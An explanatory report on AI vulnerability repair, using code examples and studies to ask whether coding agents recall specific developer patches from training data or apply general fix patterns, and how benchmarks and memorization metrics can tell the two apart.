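# Recalled patches and general fix patterns in AI vulnerability repair

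## Software vulnerabilities, their standard fixes and how AI repair is tested

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to write the code change that removes a security flaw from a program. Part of its appeal is speed. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Google's Project Zero team that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a vulnerability in 2021. Most current systems use a large language model, often running as an agent that can open files, edit them, compile the result and try again. These models learn from very large collections of public text and code, which probably include the actual patches for many known flaws and almost certainly include many explanations and examples of how to fix flaws of the same kind.

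The programmers of OpenEXR, an open-source library for high-quality image files, fixed one flaw by adding a boundary check that prints an error message when it fails. Shen and colleagues gave the unfixed code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same control flow and return value. It also wrote a slightly different error message, added a comment, and changed a loop bound that the programmers had left alone.

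Codex may have reproduced OpenEXR's own patch from its training data (specific recall). It may have applied a remedy that is widely taught in guides to secure programming, without having seen this patch (pattern application). Or it may have worked out from the code what went wrong and written the check needed to fix it. Without recall, Codex would have arrived at a similar patch independently, because the code and the remedy left little room for a different one. The new lines look much the same whichever explanation is true. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a system to fix a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, since there is then no patch to recall.

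### Some vocabulary

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to make a program leak data, crash or run the attacker's own code. Once it is public, it usually gets a numbered record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared international catalogue. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, sorts flaws by kind. For example, CWE-787 covers out-of-bounds writes in any program.

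A patch is a change to source code, usually written as a list of removed and added lines. The developer patch is the one a project's own programmers used to fix a given vulnerability.

A crash trace lists the functions that were running when the program failed, each one having called the next. Many memory errors cause no immediate crash in an ordinary build, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer, extra checking code that stops the program at an illegal memory access and prints the trace. The trace shows where the program failed, but the root cause, the defect that starts the unsafe behaviour, may be elsewhere. MITRE's *CWE-416* warns that sanitizers report the error condition and not the original mistake.

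### Three flaws and their usual remedies

An out-of-bounds write puts data before the start or past the end of the buffer, the stretch of memory meant to hold it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Any Example*, use a case from eCryptfs, an encrypting file system in the Linux kernel. The code copied a key signature into a fixed-size buffer without comparing the two lengths. Simplified, the flaw and its repair look like this:

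```c
/* before */
memcpy(sig_buf, packet_sig, sig_len);

/* after */
if (sig_len > SIG_BUF_SIZE)
    return -EINVAL;          /* reject the packet */
memcpy(sig_buf, packet_sig, sig_len);
```

Liu and colleagues distinguish the violated security requirement (a write must stay inside its object) from the root cause (nobody checked the length) and the consequence (a system crash, or possibly an attacker with extra privileges). The consequence says little about how to repair the code, because many different defects end in a crash. A repair can also add the wrong check. For a similar copy in a message parser, they point out that testing whether the destination pointer is null would leave the overflow in place, even though well-formed messages would go through and functional tests would pass.

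SQL injection arises when a program pastes a user's input into a command for a database. The input can then change the command. The standard repair is a parameterized query, which keeps the command and the input apart:

```java
// before
String q = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'";
ResultSet r = conn.createStatement().executeQuery(q);

// after
PreparedStatement s =
    conn.prepareStatement("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?");
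s.setString(1, name);
ResultSet r = s.executeQuery();
```

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, explains the difference in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* with the input `tom' or '1'='1`. In the old code above, that input makes the query return every row where the owner is tom or 1 equals 1, which is every row in the table. In the new code, the database searches for an owner whose name is that exact string and presumably finds none. Table and column names cannot be parameters, so for those OWASP recommends checking the input against a list of permitted values.

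The third flaw, use-after-free, comes from C's manual handling of memory. A program requests a block of memory and later frees it, after which the system may hand the same block out for another purpose. A pointer that still holds the old address is "dangling", and using it can corrupt whatever now lives there. This example adapts one from MITRE:

```c
/* before */
if (err) {
    failed = 1;
    free(msg);
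}
/* ... many lines later ... */
if (failed)
    log_error("operation aborted", msg);   /* msg is gone */

/* after */
if (err)
    failed = 1;
/* ... many lines later ... */
if (failed) {
    log_error("operation aborted", msg);
    free(msg);
}
```

The repair keeps the memory allocated until its last use. *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory*, a CERT coding rule from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, recommends this fix and notes that the code that allocates memory is typically far from the code that frees it, which makes such flaws hard to recognise.

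A quicker habit is to set a pointer to null as soon as you free it, which CMU SEI's *MEM01-C. Store a new value in pointers immediately after free()* describes as simple yet effective. MITRE rates this only as defense in depth. In the example above, the program would still reach the logging call, now with a null pointer, and might crash there or lose the message. Setting one pointer to null also leaves any copies of the address in other structures dangling, so MITRE warns that the habit is less useful with complex data structures.

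The right repair depends heavily on the code, as a flaw in the image library libwmf (CVE-2009-1364) shows. The program called `realloc` to enlarge a list. `realloc` may move the data and free the old block, but the program kept writing through the old address. CMU SEI's printed repair is a single assignment that replaces the old address with the new one. Setting the old pointer to null would only have turned the flaw into a crash at the next write.

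### Where programmers, and models, can learn these remedies

The standard fixes for common vulnerabilities are publicly documented. CWE entries list mitigations, often with an effectiveness rating. MITRE's *CWE-787* recommends checking buffer boundaries and replacing unlimited copy functions with ones that take a length. It rates the replacement as only moderately effective because people still miscalculate the length. MITRE's *CWE-89* recommends parameterized queries for SQL injection, as does CMU SEI's *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection* for Java. CMU SEI's *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data* shows several overflows, each with flawed code followed by repaired code.

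The same examples also appear in more than one source. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), a tutorial for developers, prints almost exactly the Java lines that OWASP uses for its safe query. Even security advisories, which are written to announce flaws, often indicate the fix. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, links more than 17,000 vulnerabilities to the out-of-bounds write class. The advisory for one of them, CVE-2026-0123, attributes the flaw to "a missing bounds check", which implies that the fix is to add one.

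So a model could write a sound bounds check for OpenEXR without having seen OpenEXR's patch. But the two kinds of knowledge can be hard to separate because one document may contain both. MEM30-C explains a general rule partly by showing the flawed libwmf function and a repair for it. A model trained on that page has seen both the rule and a fix for one particular vulnerability.

### Anatomy of a repair test

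SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++ that Shen and colleagues used for their first experiments, has the usual parts. A test of this type runs roughly as follows:

1. The benchmark's builders choose a vulnerability from public records and restore a version of the project that still contains it.
2. They package the code with a proof of concept (PoC), which is an input that triggers the vulnerability, together with the sanitizer report and the commands that build and run the program.
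3. The agent reads the report, explores the code and edits it. It can recompile and rerun the PoC until it is satisfied or its budget runs out. Shen and colleagues set a cap of $5 per task for most agents.
4. A script builds the patched program and runs the PoC again. If the sanitizer reports no error, the patch passes.
5. Some benchmarks then run the project's own unit tests, or further inputs, to find out whether the patch broke anything.

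Other tests give the model much more information about the fault. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, object to earlier studies that removed the exact faulty lines and asked the model to fill the gap. That format turns repair into code completion, and a model that has seen the finished file may complete it from memory. An agent given a full repository and a crash report must at least find the faulty code itself. When Shen and colleagues ran their own benchmark, PatchBench, they also switched off web search so that no agent could look up the developer patch, though a model could still recall what it had learned in training.

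### Passing the tests and being correct

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests. Camporese and Massacci explain that a plausible patch may be correct, or it may be overfitted, meaning it passes the tests but leaves the root cause in place. A patch can also remove the vulnerability but quietly break something else.

They define a correct patch as one equivalent in meaning to the developer's. This definition is practical but imperfect. When Shen and colleagues audited developer patches by hand, they found that some commits labelled as security fixes did not remove the root cause, and that many included unrelated changes. They discarded the tasks with faulty fixes and cleaned up the rest. It seems better to define a correct patch as one that removes the root cause and preserves the program's intended behaviour, whoever wrote it.

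A flaw (CVE-2022-1276) in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows that a patch can pass its tests and still be far from correct. mruby compiles a program into bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compared the argument count with the wrong constant and skipped the packing. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, treated an ordinary value as the address of an array, and read memory out of bounds.

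The sanitizer's trace showed only the virtual machine, where the crash happened. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while the agent added a check in the virtual machine that the value was an array. This is a symptom guard, a check at the point of the crash that leaves the root cause in place. It stopped the PoC, but a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still caused an out-of-bounds read because it went through a different routine. Worse, if the first argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program continued with the wrong arguments and no error.

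PatchBench tries to catch such patches by testing more inputs. Two fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically, each run for ten minutes on the vulnerable code. Inputs that trigger the same flaw must no longer cause a sanitizer error after the agent's patch. Harmless inputs must produce the same output as with a hand-checked reference patch, and the project's unit tests must still pass. Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of tasks, but only 59.2% of its patches passed all the checks. Some wrong patches may well pass these checks too, since twenty minutes of fuzzing covers only a small part of the inputs a program can receive.

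### How public patches get into training data

Open-source projects mostly fix flaws in public. The developer's patch becomes a commit, a lasting entry in the project's history, and advisories often link to it. Maintainers then copy the change into older versions they still support. Liu and colleagues found enough of these copies, called backports, that they grouped equivalent ones into families.

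Researchers also collect security patches for study, in the datasets PatchDB, CVEfixes and MegaVul. ARVO, the dataset from which Shen and colleagues drew their tasks, includes the input that triggers each vulnerability and the developer's patch for it. A company that trains a model on public code will therefore tend to have fixes as well as vulnerabilities in its training data, unless it filters the fixes out.

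A model cannot have learned from a patch that first became public after its training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. The relevant date is when any copy of the patch first became public, which can be well before the benchmark paper came out. Camporese and Massacci give the example of PrimeVul, a dataset of vulnerable and fixed functions. Its paper came out at a conference in May 2025, but the data had been on GitHub since March 2024 and the commits inside it were older still. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, may therefore have trained on them even though it is older than the paper.

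For most commercial models, outsiders cannot check directly whether a patch or a copy of it was in the training data, because the companies do not release that data. Outsiders usually infer this exposure from when and where the patch was published. Even a model that was exposed to a patch may not have retained any of it.

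## What a fix pattern decides and what it leaves to the programmer

Someone who knows the general fix for a flaw still has to turn it into a patch for a particular program. Before asking where a model got its patch, it helps to know how much of the patch the general fix could have supplied.

### The operation, the condition and the change

Liu and colleagues define a fix pattern as a recurring way of changing code to satisfy a security requirement. Each pattern links an operation or piece of data that needs protection, the condition it must meet, and the change that makes the condition hold. For example, if the operation is a read from an input buffer, the condition might be that enough input remains, and the change might be to add a check just before the read.

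A fix pattern is defined by what the edit ensures, not by the form of the edit. An early return and an `if` wrapped around a copy can both stop the copy from overflowing its destination, so they count as the same pattern. "Add an `if`" is not a pattern, because the new condition might check the length of a read, the validity of a pointer or the state of an object.

Earlier researchers defined fix patterns more by the form of the edit. VuRLE (Ma et al., 2017) learned templates of edits and their surrounding code from pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, then used them to find and fix similar flaws. Getafix (Bader et al., 2019) learned fixes for warnings from static analysers, which look for likely mistakes without running the program. FixMiner (Koyuncu et al., 2020) represented code as syntax trees and grouped small, recurring tree edits.

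Knowing the form of an edit can leave most of the repair unspecified. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VulKey*, read fixes for out-of-bounds writes and found that just over half (121 of 234) inserted a range check. The checks had little else in common. Some tested a computed length or the height of an image, others tested an array index, and one stopped processing any packet with a payload under 22 bytes.

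VulKey, their repair system, therefore stores each pattern as a kind of flaw, a type of edit and a "key element", a snippet copied verbatim from the patch. The snippet makes the pattern more informative but also closer to the original patch. For example, `payload_size < 22` is probably useless outside programs that handle the same protocol. A pattern with enough detail is the same as the patch, so the two are distinct only if patterns stay fairly general, as Liu and colleagues' do.

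### What 3,816 patches contain

Two members of Liu's team first read 300 patches from the ARVO dataset and labelled what the changed lines did. Adding a check before an operation was the most common action, and most patches combined several actions.

The main study covered 3,816 C and C++ patches from 348 repositories. To group them, the team turned each patch into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that similar changes get similar numbers. One method used CodeReviewer, a model trained on code review. It encoded each changed function f as it stood before the patch (u) and after it (v), took the difference, scaled it to length 1, and combined the results for all m functions in the patch:

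```
d_f = (v_f - u_f) / |v_f - u_f|
z   = (d_1 + ... + d_m) / |d_1 + ... + d_m|
```

Taking the difference removes much of what the two versions share, so z mainly reflects the change. Another method encoded the whole patch at once, and two simpler ones used only the edits to the syntax tree. The team sorted the patches into 64 groups with each method.

Separately, language models assigned each patch to one of twelve broad categories. Qwen3.8 labelled every patch twice, once from the code alone and once with explanatory text such as the commit message. GPT-6 Luna decided the cases where the two labels differed or confidence was low. A human auditor agreed with 79 of 100 labels, so the smaller shares below are approximate, but errors at that rate could not change which category comes first.

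| Category | Typical change | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Check and reject | Refuse an operation when a condition fails | 53.9% |
| Protect object lifetime | Keep an object valid while the program uses it | 7.9% |
| Initialize or clear state | Set memory before use or output | 7.8% |
| Release and clean up | Correct a missing or repeated release | 6.1% |
| Bound processing | Limit a length, count or workload | 5.2% |
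| Correct size or position | Fix a length, offset or index calculation | 4.7% |
| Coordinate concurrent access | Synchronize threads that share data | 3.4% |
| Provide capacity | Allocate enough space | 2.8% |
| Restrict privileges or features | Remove permissions or functions nobody needs | 2.6% |
| Change numeric representation | Correct a number's type, width or sign | 2.3% |
| Separate data from instructions | Keep input as data in commands and queries | 0.8% |
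| Propagate failure | Return an error that the code used to ignore | 0.6% |
| Undetermined | | 1.8% |

The automatic groups were only a rough guide to patterns. Even with the best of the four methods, two patches from unrelated projects in the same group shared one of 22 finer labels only 14% of the time. To find concrete patterns, the team read the code in the groups and then had language-model agents check each candidate pattern against the group's patches.

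One fix pattern keeps room for the zero byte that ends a string in C. Three projects implemented it differently: ROS limited the input, GPAC set the reserved byte to zero, and ssdp-responder made the buffer one byte larger. Each fix falls into a different category in the table. The shares therefore describe broad approaches to repair, and the 53.9% figure does not mean that this many flaws have the same remedy.

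### Why C and C++ data understate injection

Separating data from instructions, the category that includes parameterized queries, accounts for only 0.8% of these patches. The choice of languages is probably the main reason, since C and C++ programmers manage memory by hand and build web pages or database queries less often than PHP programmers do.

*Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that buffer errors were the most common flaw in C files, while cross-site scripting was the most common in PHP files. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's input ends up in a web page as code that other people's browsers run. It was also the most common weakness in the first release of *CVEfixes* (2021), which covered 5,365 CVEs in many languages. Liu and colleagues used *CVEfixes* as a source, but took only C and C++ patches from it.

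Rankings that include web languages put injection much higher. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), cross-site scripting ranks first and SQL injection second, ahead of out-of-bounds writes (fifth) and use-after-free (seventh). Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches. About 36% of the single-patch fixes were in C or C++, and about 29% were in PHP or JavaScript. Among the fixes that took several patches, 519 were for cross-site scripting, 133 for out-of-bounds writes and 100 for SQL injection.

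Security companies that track WordPress, a website system built on PHP, report similar figures. Patchstack attributed 34.7% of WordPress vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 to cross-site scripting. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 736 cases of cross-site scripting, 147 of SQL injection, and 753 of missing authorization for the first quarter of 2026.

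These figures count flaws, so they do not give a web equivalent of the 0.8% share of fixes. The web share is almost certainly much higher. Checks would probably still be common, since the obvious repair for missing authorization is to check the user's permission before acting.

### The same requirement, different repairs

Even within C and C++, several fix patterns can remain possible once it is known what went wrong. To measure this, Liu and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities into 12 classes by the security requirement they violate. "Memory-bounds" covers accesses outside an object, "object-state" covers uses of freed memory, and "resource-holding" covers memory or files that a program fails to release. GPT-6 Luna assigned the classes from CVE descriptions without seeing the patches. The team also removed any mention of the remedy from the descriptions so that the class would not simply encode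 the fix. About a quarter of the 3,888 descriptions got no class, mostly because they reported a symptom such as a crash without explaining its cause.

Some classes come close to settling the pattern. Among resource-holding patches, 67.8% release or clean up something, compared with 2.2% of other patches. The 969 memory-bounds patches are much more varied:

- 22% check an access against the extent of the object
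- 11% check how much input remains
- 11% limit the amount of processing
- 10% check the capacity of the destination
- 9% correct a size or position
- 8% provide more space

A CWE label may narrow the choice even less. Vulnerabilities whose only label was CWE-20, improper input validation, fell into 11 of the 12 classes.

Flaws can also form a chain, in which one causes another, and the programmer then has to decide where to fix it. In an ImageMagick case, an integer overflow led to an out-of-bounds write, so a programmer could in principle correct the arithmetic or check the write. This was the most common kind of chain. Of the 198 descriptions with more than one class, 134 reported one violation causing another.

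Three repairs from the study show how much depends on the code. In each program, an index could fall outside its table.

- Linux's `sock_diag`, which reports on network sockets, accepted family numbers beyond the end of its table. The patch rejects them.
- tpm2-tss, a library for working with security chips, had a table of 255 entries, numbered from 0. But 255 was itself a valid index, so the patch enlarges the table to 256.
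- Linux's ib700 driver controls a watchdog, a timer that resets a computer if it hangs. The driver searched a table for an entry greater than the requested timeout. A request for 30 seconds, the maximum, matched nothing, and the search ended at index −1. The patch changes `>` to `>=`, so that the search finds the 30-second entry.

Rejecting the index would have prevented all three invalid accesses, but in tpm2-tss and the watchdog driver it would also have refused valid input. The textbook bounds check is therefore the wrong repair in those two cases, and a programmer can tell this only by knowing which inputs the program should accept.

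The watchdog's edit also appears in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. In FreeRDP, changing `>` to `>=` makes the program return an error when an index is one past the last entry. In radare2, it makes the program skip an entry at such an index. The edit excludes the boundary value in these two projects but selects it in the watchdog. A miner that recorded only the edit would store a single template for both purposes.

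Two "release and clean up" repairs can require opposite edits. In `mwifiex_tm_cmd`, part of a Linux Wi-Fi driver, three error exits left a buffer allocated, and the patch frees it before each return. In `path_openat`, which Linux uses to open files, a function called earlier had already cleaned up. Liu and colleagues link a second release to the reported use-after-free, and the patch skips that release. Automatic grouping put both patches in the same group.

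### One patch in five parts

The eCryptfs overflow, in which the kernel copied a key signature without checking its length, had a very short fix. Hicks (2009), in *eCryptfs*, added six lines to the function that parses these packets. The comments here are new, and the error message is left out:

```c
if (unlikely((*tag_11_contents_size) > max_contents_bytes)) {  /* variables, limit */
    printk(KERN_ERR "...");       /* wording of the message */
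    rc = -EINVAL;                 /* error code */
    goto out;                     /* exit */
}
```

A patch like this has five parts, and a programmer or model could get them from different places.

| Part | In the eCryptfs patch | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pattern | Reject a copy that exceeds its destination | Public teaching, with the code to confirm that it fits |
| Place | After the program reads the length, before the copy | The surrounding code |
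| Variables and limit | `*tag_11_contents_size` and `max_contents_bytes` | The surrounding code |
| Behaviour on failure | Set `-EINVAL` and jump to `out` | The surrounding code |
| Arbitrary details | The message's wording, its severity level, the `unlikely` hint | Only the original patch or a copy, barring coincidence |

MITRE and CERT both teach the bounds check, but the programmer has to read the code to rule out the alternatives. In eCryptfs, for example, the caller passes in the buffer and its size, so the parsing function cannot simply enlarge the buffer.

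A fix pattern places the check before the copy, but several lines usually satisfy that rule, and only the original patch shows which one the developer picked. Finding every place that needs the fix is harder. To fix one information leak in the Linux kernel (CVE-2012-6537), developers had to clear a structure in three functions of the same file, and Qi and colleagues found that they did this in three separate patches. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case in shescape, a JavaScript library that makes text safe to pass to a command shell. Its maintainers removed null characters in the Unix code but not in the Windows code, which failed the paper's tests.

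Experienced programmers get the variables and limit wrong too. Qi and colleagues describe a patch for the XFS file system (CVE-2012-0038) that correctly compared a count with its maximum. But the code declared the count as a signed integer, so a very large value could turn negative and pass the check. The developers corrected the type 18 days later. In another kernel patch (CVE-2018-7191), a developer added a check on the names of network devices, thinking that the validating function always returned 0 for success. It could return any non-negative number for success, so the new check rejected most valid names.

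Among the vulnerabilities that needed several patches, Qi and colleagues judged the first patch incomplete for 641 and found that it introduced a new bug for 119. These are a small part of the 25,113 vulnerabilities they collected, though their count leaves out incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed.

Sometimes the limit is not in the code. The 22-byte minimum in Li and colleagues' example comes from a protocol, so a model could learn it from the protocol's documentation. But when Wireshark, a network analyser, limits how deeply its decoder may call itself, someone has to choose the limit, and several numbers would probably work. A number the programmer could choose freely belongs with the arbitrary details, even though it affects how the program behaves.

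The neighbouring code is usually a good model for what to do on failure. For example, the check that follows Hicks's patch in the code also prints a message and sets `-EINVAL`. But copying a neighbour can go wrong. In the eCryptfs bug thread *Check max buffer lengths when parsing metadata packets*, a sister patch applied the same pattern to another packet type but needed a different exit. A developer replaced it because its `goto out` should have been `goto out_free`, presumably because the function had already allocated something that it needed to free before returning.

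The arbitrary details have no effect on whether the copy is safe. `unlikely` is a hint that helps the compiler produce faster code. Hicks logged the problem as an error, while the next check in the function logs a warning. Another programmer could reasonably have left out `unlikely`, logged a warning instead, or written a different message.

### Remedies with one standard form and remedies without

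How much each part matters varies widely between flaws. For a typical SQL injection, public teaching covers almost the whole repair. The pattern is a parameterized query, the place is where the program builds the query, and the variables are the ones the program was pasting into it. The repair usually needs no new behaviour on failure, because the database treats malicious input as an ordinary string. Luo and colleagues describe fixes for SQL injection as well established and template-like.

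Cross-site scripting is harder to fix with a general pattern than some other injection flaws. The general remedy is to encode user input before it reaches the page, but the correct encoding depends on whether the input lands in ordinary text, in a link or inside a script. Luo and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty with these flaws because of this dependence on context, even though the flaws are the most common type in their benchmark.

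C also has standard forms. In two of the three functions that leaked information in CVE-2012-6537, the developers added the same line, `memset(p, 0, sizeof(*p))`, which sets the whole structure to zero. In the third, they added it inside a loop with a different pointer name. Someone who knew the pattern and had found the three functions would have had little left to decide.

Fixing lifetime errors takes much more knowledge of the project. Li and colleagues examined 167 fixes for use-after-free and found two main strategies. Some patches add a lock, so that one thread cannot free an object while another is using it. Others add a reference count, which keeps the object allocated until nothing is using it. Both strategies are common knowledge and often consist of inserting a function call. To choose between them, a programmer has to know which other parts of the program can reach the object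 and when each one finishes with it. To add a lock, they also need to know which lock protects the object elsewhere, because a new lock that no other code takes would have no effect.

Liu and colleagues found a similar spread among patches for object-state flaws, the class that includes use-after-free. About 37% protect an object's lifetime, 21% initialize or clear state, and 9% coordinate threads.

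The information required for a lifetime repair can in principle be found in the rest of the code, but it may be several files away. For `path_openat`, the correct fix depended on knowing that `do_tmpfile()` had already done the cleanup. If a model skips the second release without having read `do_tmpfile()`, it either guessed correctly or learned about the earlier cleanup in training, possibly from the patch itself.

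## What it means to recall one particular patch

Suppose a model skips the second release in `path_openat` without having read `do_tmpfile()`, and someone concludes that it recalled the patch. They may mean only that the patch was in the training data. They may also mean that the model would have failed without it, which is a much stronger statement and needs different evidence. It helps to separate four claims:

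- Exposure: the patch, or a copy of it, was in the training data.
- Retention: the trained model holds enough of the patch that some prompt would bring it out.
- Use: the retained patch contributed to the fix the model wrote this time.
- Need: the model would not have written a working fix if its training data had lacked the patch.

A model recalls a particular patch when it uses its memory of that patch to write a fix, even if it could have fixed the flaw without it. Someone who wants to predict how a model will do on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet cares mostly about whether the model needed that memory.

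### How each claim can hold without the next

Models are probably often trained on patches without memorizing them. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in that data. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training set. Larger models in a family memorized more, so the share may well be higher in today's models. Still, a patch that appeared once, in a project with few forks, may not be recoverable from the model at all.

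A model can also retain a patch but not use it, because retrieval depends on the prompt. On a test set weighted towards frequently repeated text, the same 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) of the original, and 65% when given 450. Repair tests probably favour recall, because an agent that opens the vulnerable file sees hundreds of lines that match the original almost exactly.

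Programmers sometimes copy code they could easily have written afresh, as one did in a copyright case between Oracle and Google. Part of Oracle's suit over Android concerned `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function that checks whether a range of positions lies inside an array. According to the Federal Circuit's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), the engineer who wrote it at Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought, went on to work for Google and contributed two files containing it to Android. Google conceded the copying but argued that nine lines were too few to matter. The jury found infringement and the appeals court upheld the verdict, citing testimony that Android devices call the function 2,600 times just while powering on. The engineer could easily have written the function again. The Verge (2017) quotes the trial judge, William Alsup, who also programs, as saying "I have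 written blocks of code like rangeCheck a hundred times or more". Google's admission established that the lines had been copied, but a language model cannot reliably testify about whether it has copied code.

A model could reproduce one project's parameterized query from memory even if it would have written the same query without remembering it. Whether such recall makes a test score unreliable is a separate question.

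### Completing a patch word for word

Researchers have several definitions of memorization, and they give different answers for different patches. Two invented patches show this. One is a null check, which stops a function when a memory allocation has failed:

```c
if (!ctx) {
    return -ENOMEM;
}
```

The other is a 60-line change to a video decoder. It replaces a table of limits with new values, such as 1847 and 613, that the programmer found by trial and error.

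Carlini and colleagues use a definition based on verbatim extraction. For a chosen prompt length of k tokens, they call a string s extractable from a model f if some prompt p of that length meets two conditions:

```
p followed by s occurs in the training data,  and  f(p) = s
```

Here f(p) is the text the model produces from the prompt p when it always picks the most probable next token. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

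By this definition, the null check would probably count as memorized if its file was in the training data. But almost any model trained on C could complete it from the surrounding code, which has just allocated `ctx` and returns `-ENOMEM` in neighbouring checks. To measure how often models complete sequences this way, Carlini and colleagues gave the same test sequences to GPT-2, an earlier model trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. They also required 50 matching tokens, which excludes a lone null check but not a patch that adds several similar ones.

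A verbatim match to the decoder patch would be strong evidence of recall, because a model could hardly arrive at 1847 and 613 by reading the code. But a definition that requires a verbatim match would miss the patch if the model kept every constant and renamed the variables.

One way to discount ordinary text is to ask how likely it is in general. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, count s as memorized only if two conditions hold, for chosen thresholds m and n:

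```
P(s | p) > m    and    P(s | p) / P(s) > n
```

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s. P(s) is the average probability of s after many passages drawn at random from the training data. If s is likely after all sorts of text, the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is small. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would have counted as memorized under a simpler test failed this one.

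The ratio seems less suitable for patches. A null check on a pointer named `packet_sig` is very unlikely after random text but very likely after a line that allocates `packet_sig`, so it would get a high ratio even if the model had only copied the name from that line. The decoder patch would also get a high ratio, but for a better reason.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argue that verbatim completion covers several different phenomena. They took sequences that the Pythia models could complete, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, and sorted them by simple rules:

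- Recitation: the sequence has at least 6 duplicates in the training data. Software licences are a typical case.
- Reconstruction: the sequence repeats a short phrase or counts upwards, so a model can continue it without having seen it.
- Recollection: everything else.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. That suggests bigger models are better at memorizing text they have rarely seen, such as a patch that appears once or twice in the training data.

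The rule for reconstruction covers only repetition and counting, so it leaves out a null check, even though a model can rebuild one from a general template. The null check and the lines around it would count as recitation if that stretch of code had been copied often enough, and otherwise as recollection. Prashanth and colleagues note that the code in their recollection group consists largely of templates that their rule does not cover. The decoder patch would be recollection if it appeared once and recitation if maintainers had backported it to six or more older versions. The category therefore depends heavily on how often a patch was copied, and less on whether a model needed it.

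### Comparing models trained with and without the patch

A more direct way to measure need is to train a model without the patch and see what changes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization this way for models that label things, such as images. A is the training method, S the training data, and h the resulting model, which varies by chance from one training run to the next:

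```
mem(A, S, i) =   Pr[ h(x_i) = y_i ]   when h is trained on S
               - Pr[ h(x_i) = y_i ]   when h is trained on S without example i
```

The model has memorized the label y_i if it gets x_i right after training on the example and would probably get it wrong otherwise. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for the difference between the probabilities of a correct answer with and without the example.

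Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to running text. They compare average performance M over many training sets, some with the document x and some without it:

```
mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ]  -  E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]
```

Retraining a model for every document would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections and reused them for every document in that collection. Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. M was the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly.

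The results fit the intuition. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about stock options, which follow a template and differ mainly in company and prices, scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them had not learned them.

The null check should score close to zero because models that never saw this copy will write it just as well. The decoder patch should score high if the model learned it and the data contained no other copies. But its score may be high if M measures whether the model reproduces the developer's text and low if M measures whether the model's repair passes, because a different set of limits might also stop the overflow.

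Nobody is likely to train a frontier model hundreds of times for this purpose. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used an approximation that takes less compute. They compared two versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, one saved before a late stage of training and one saved after it. They asked both versions to complete functions from the data added at that stage. A coding agent then wrote ten inputs for each function and ran the original and the two completions on them. A completion counted as equivalent if it behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.

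Depending on the dataset, 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions were reproduced only by the later version, in text that differed substantially from the original. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version rebuilt the same logic with a different structure, while the earlier version wrote something unrelated. A verbatim test would miss this kind of recall in the decoder patch.

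The comparison can err in either direction. The late stage also added other data that may have made the model better at programming generally, which would inflate the count. The "before" version had already been trained on part of the code, which would lower the count.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The counterfactual comparison can also measure the contribution of a fix pattern. Suppose researchers train three models and have each attempt to repair the same vulnerability many times. These numbers are invented:

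| Training data | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the developer patch | 80% |
| Everything except the developer patch | 75% |
| No developer patch and no other example of the fix pattern | 10% |

Removing the patch from the training data lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points (80 − 75), so the patch accounts for those points. Removing the other examples as well lowers it by another 65 (75 − 10), which the pattern accounts for. The last 10 come from neither. Perhaps the model sometimes works out the repair from the code and what it knows about C. On these figures, the patch contributed little to success even though it was in the training data.

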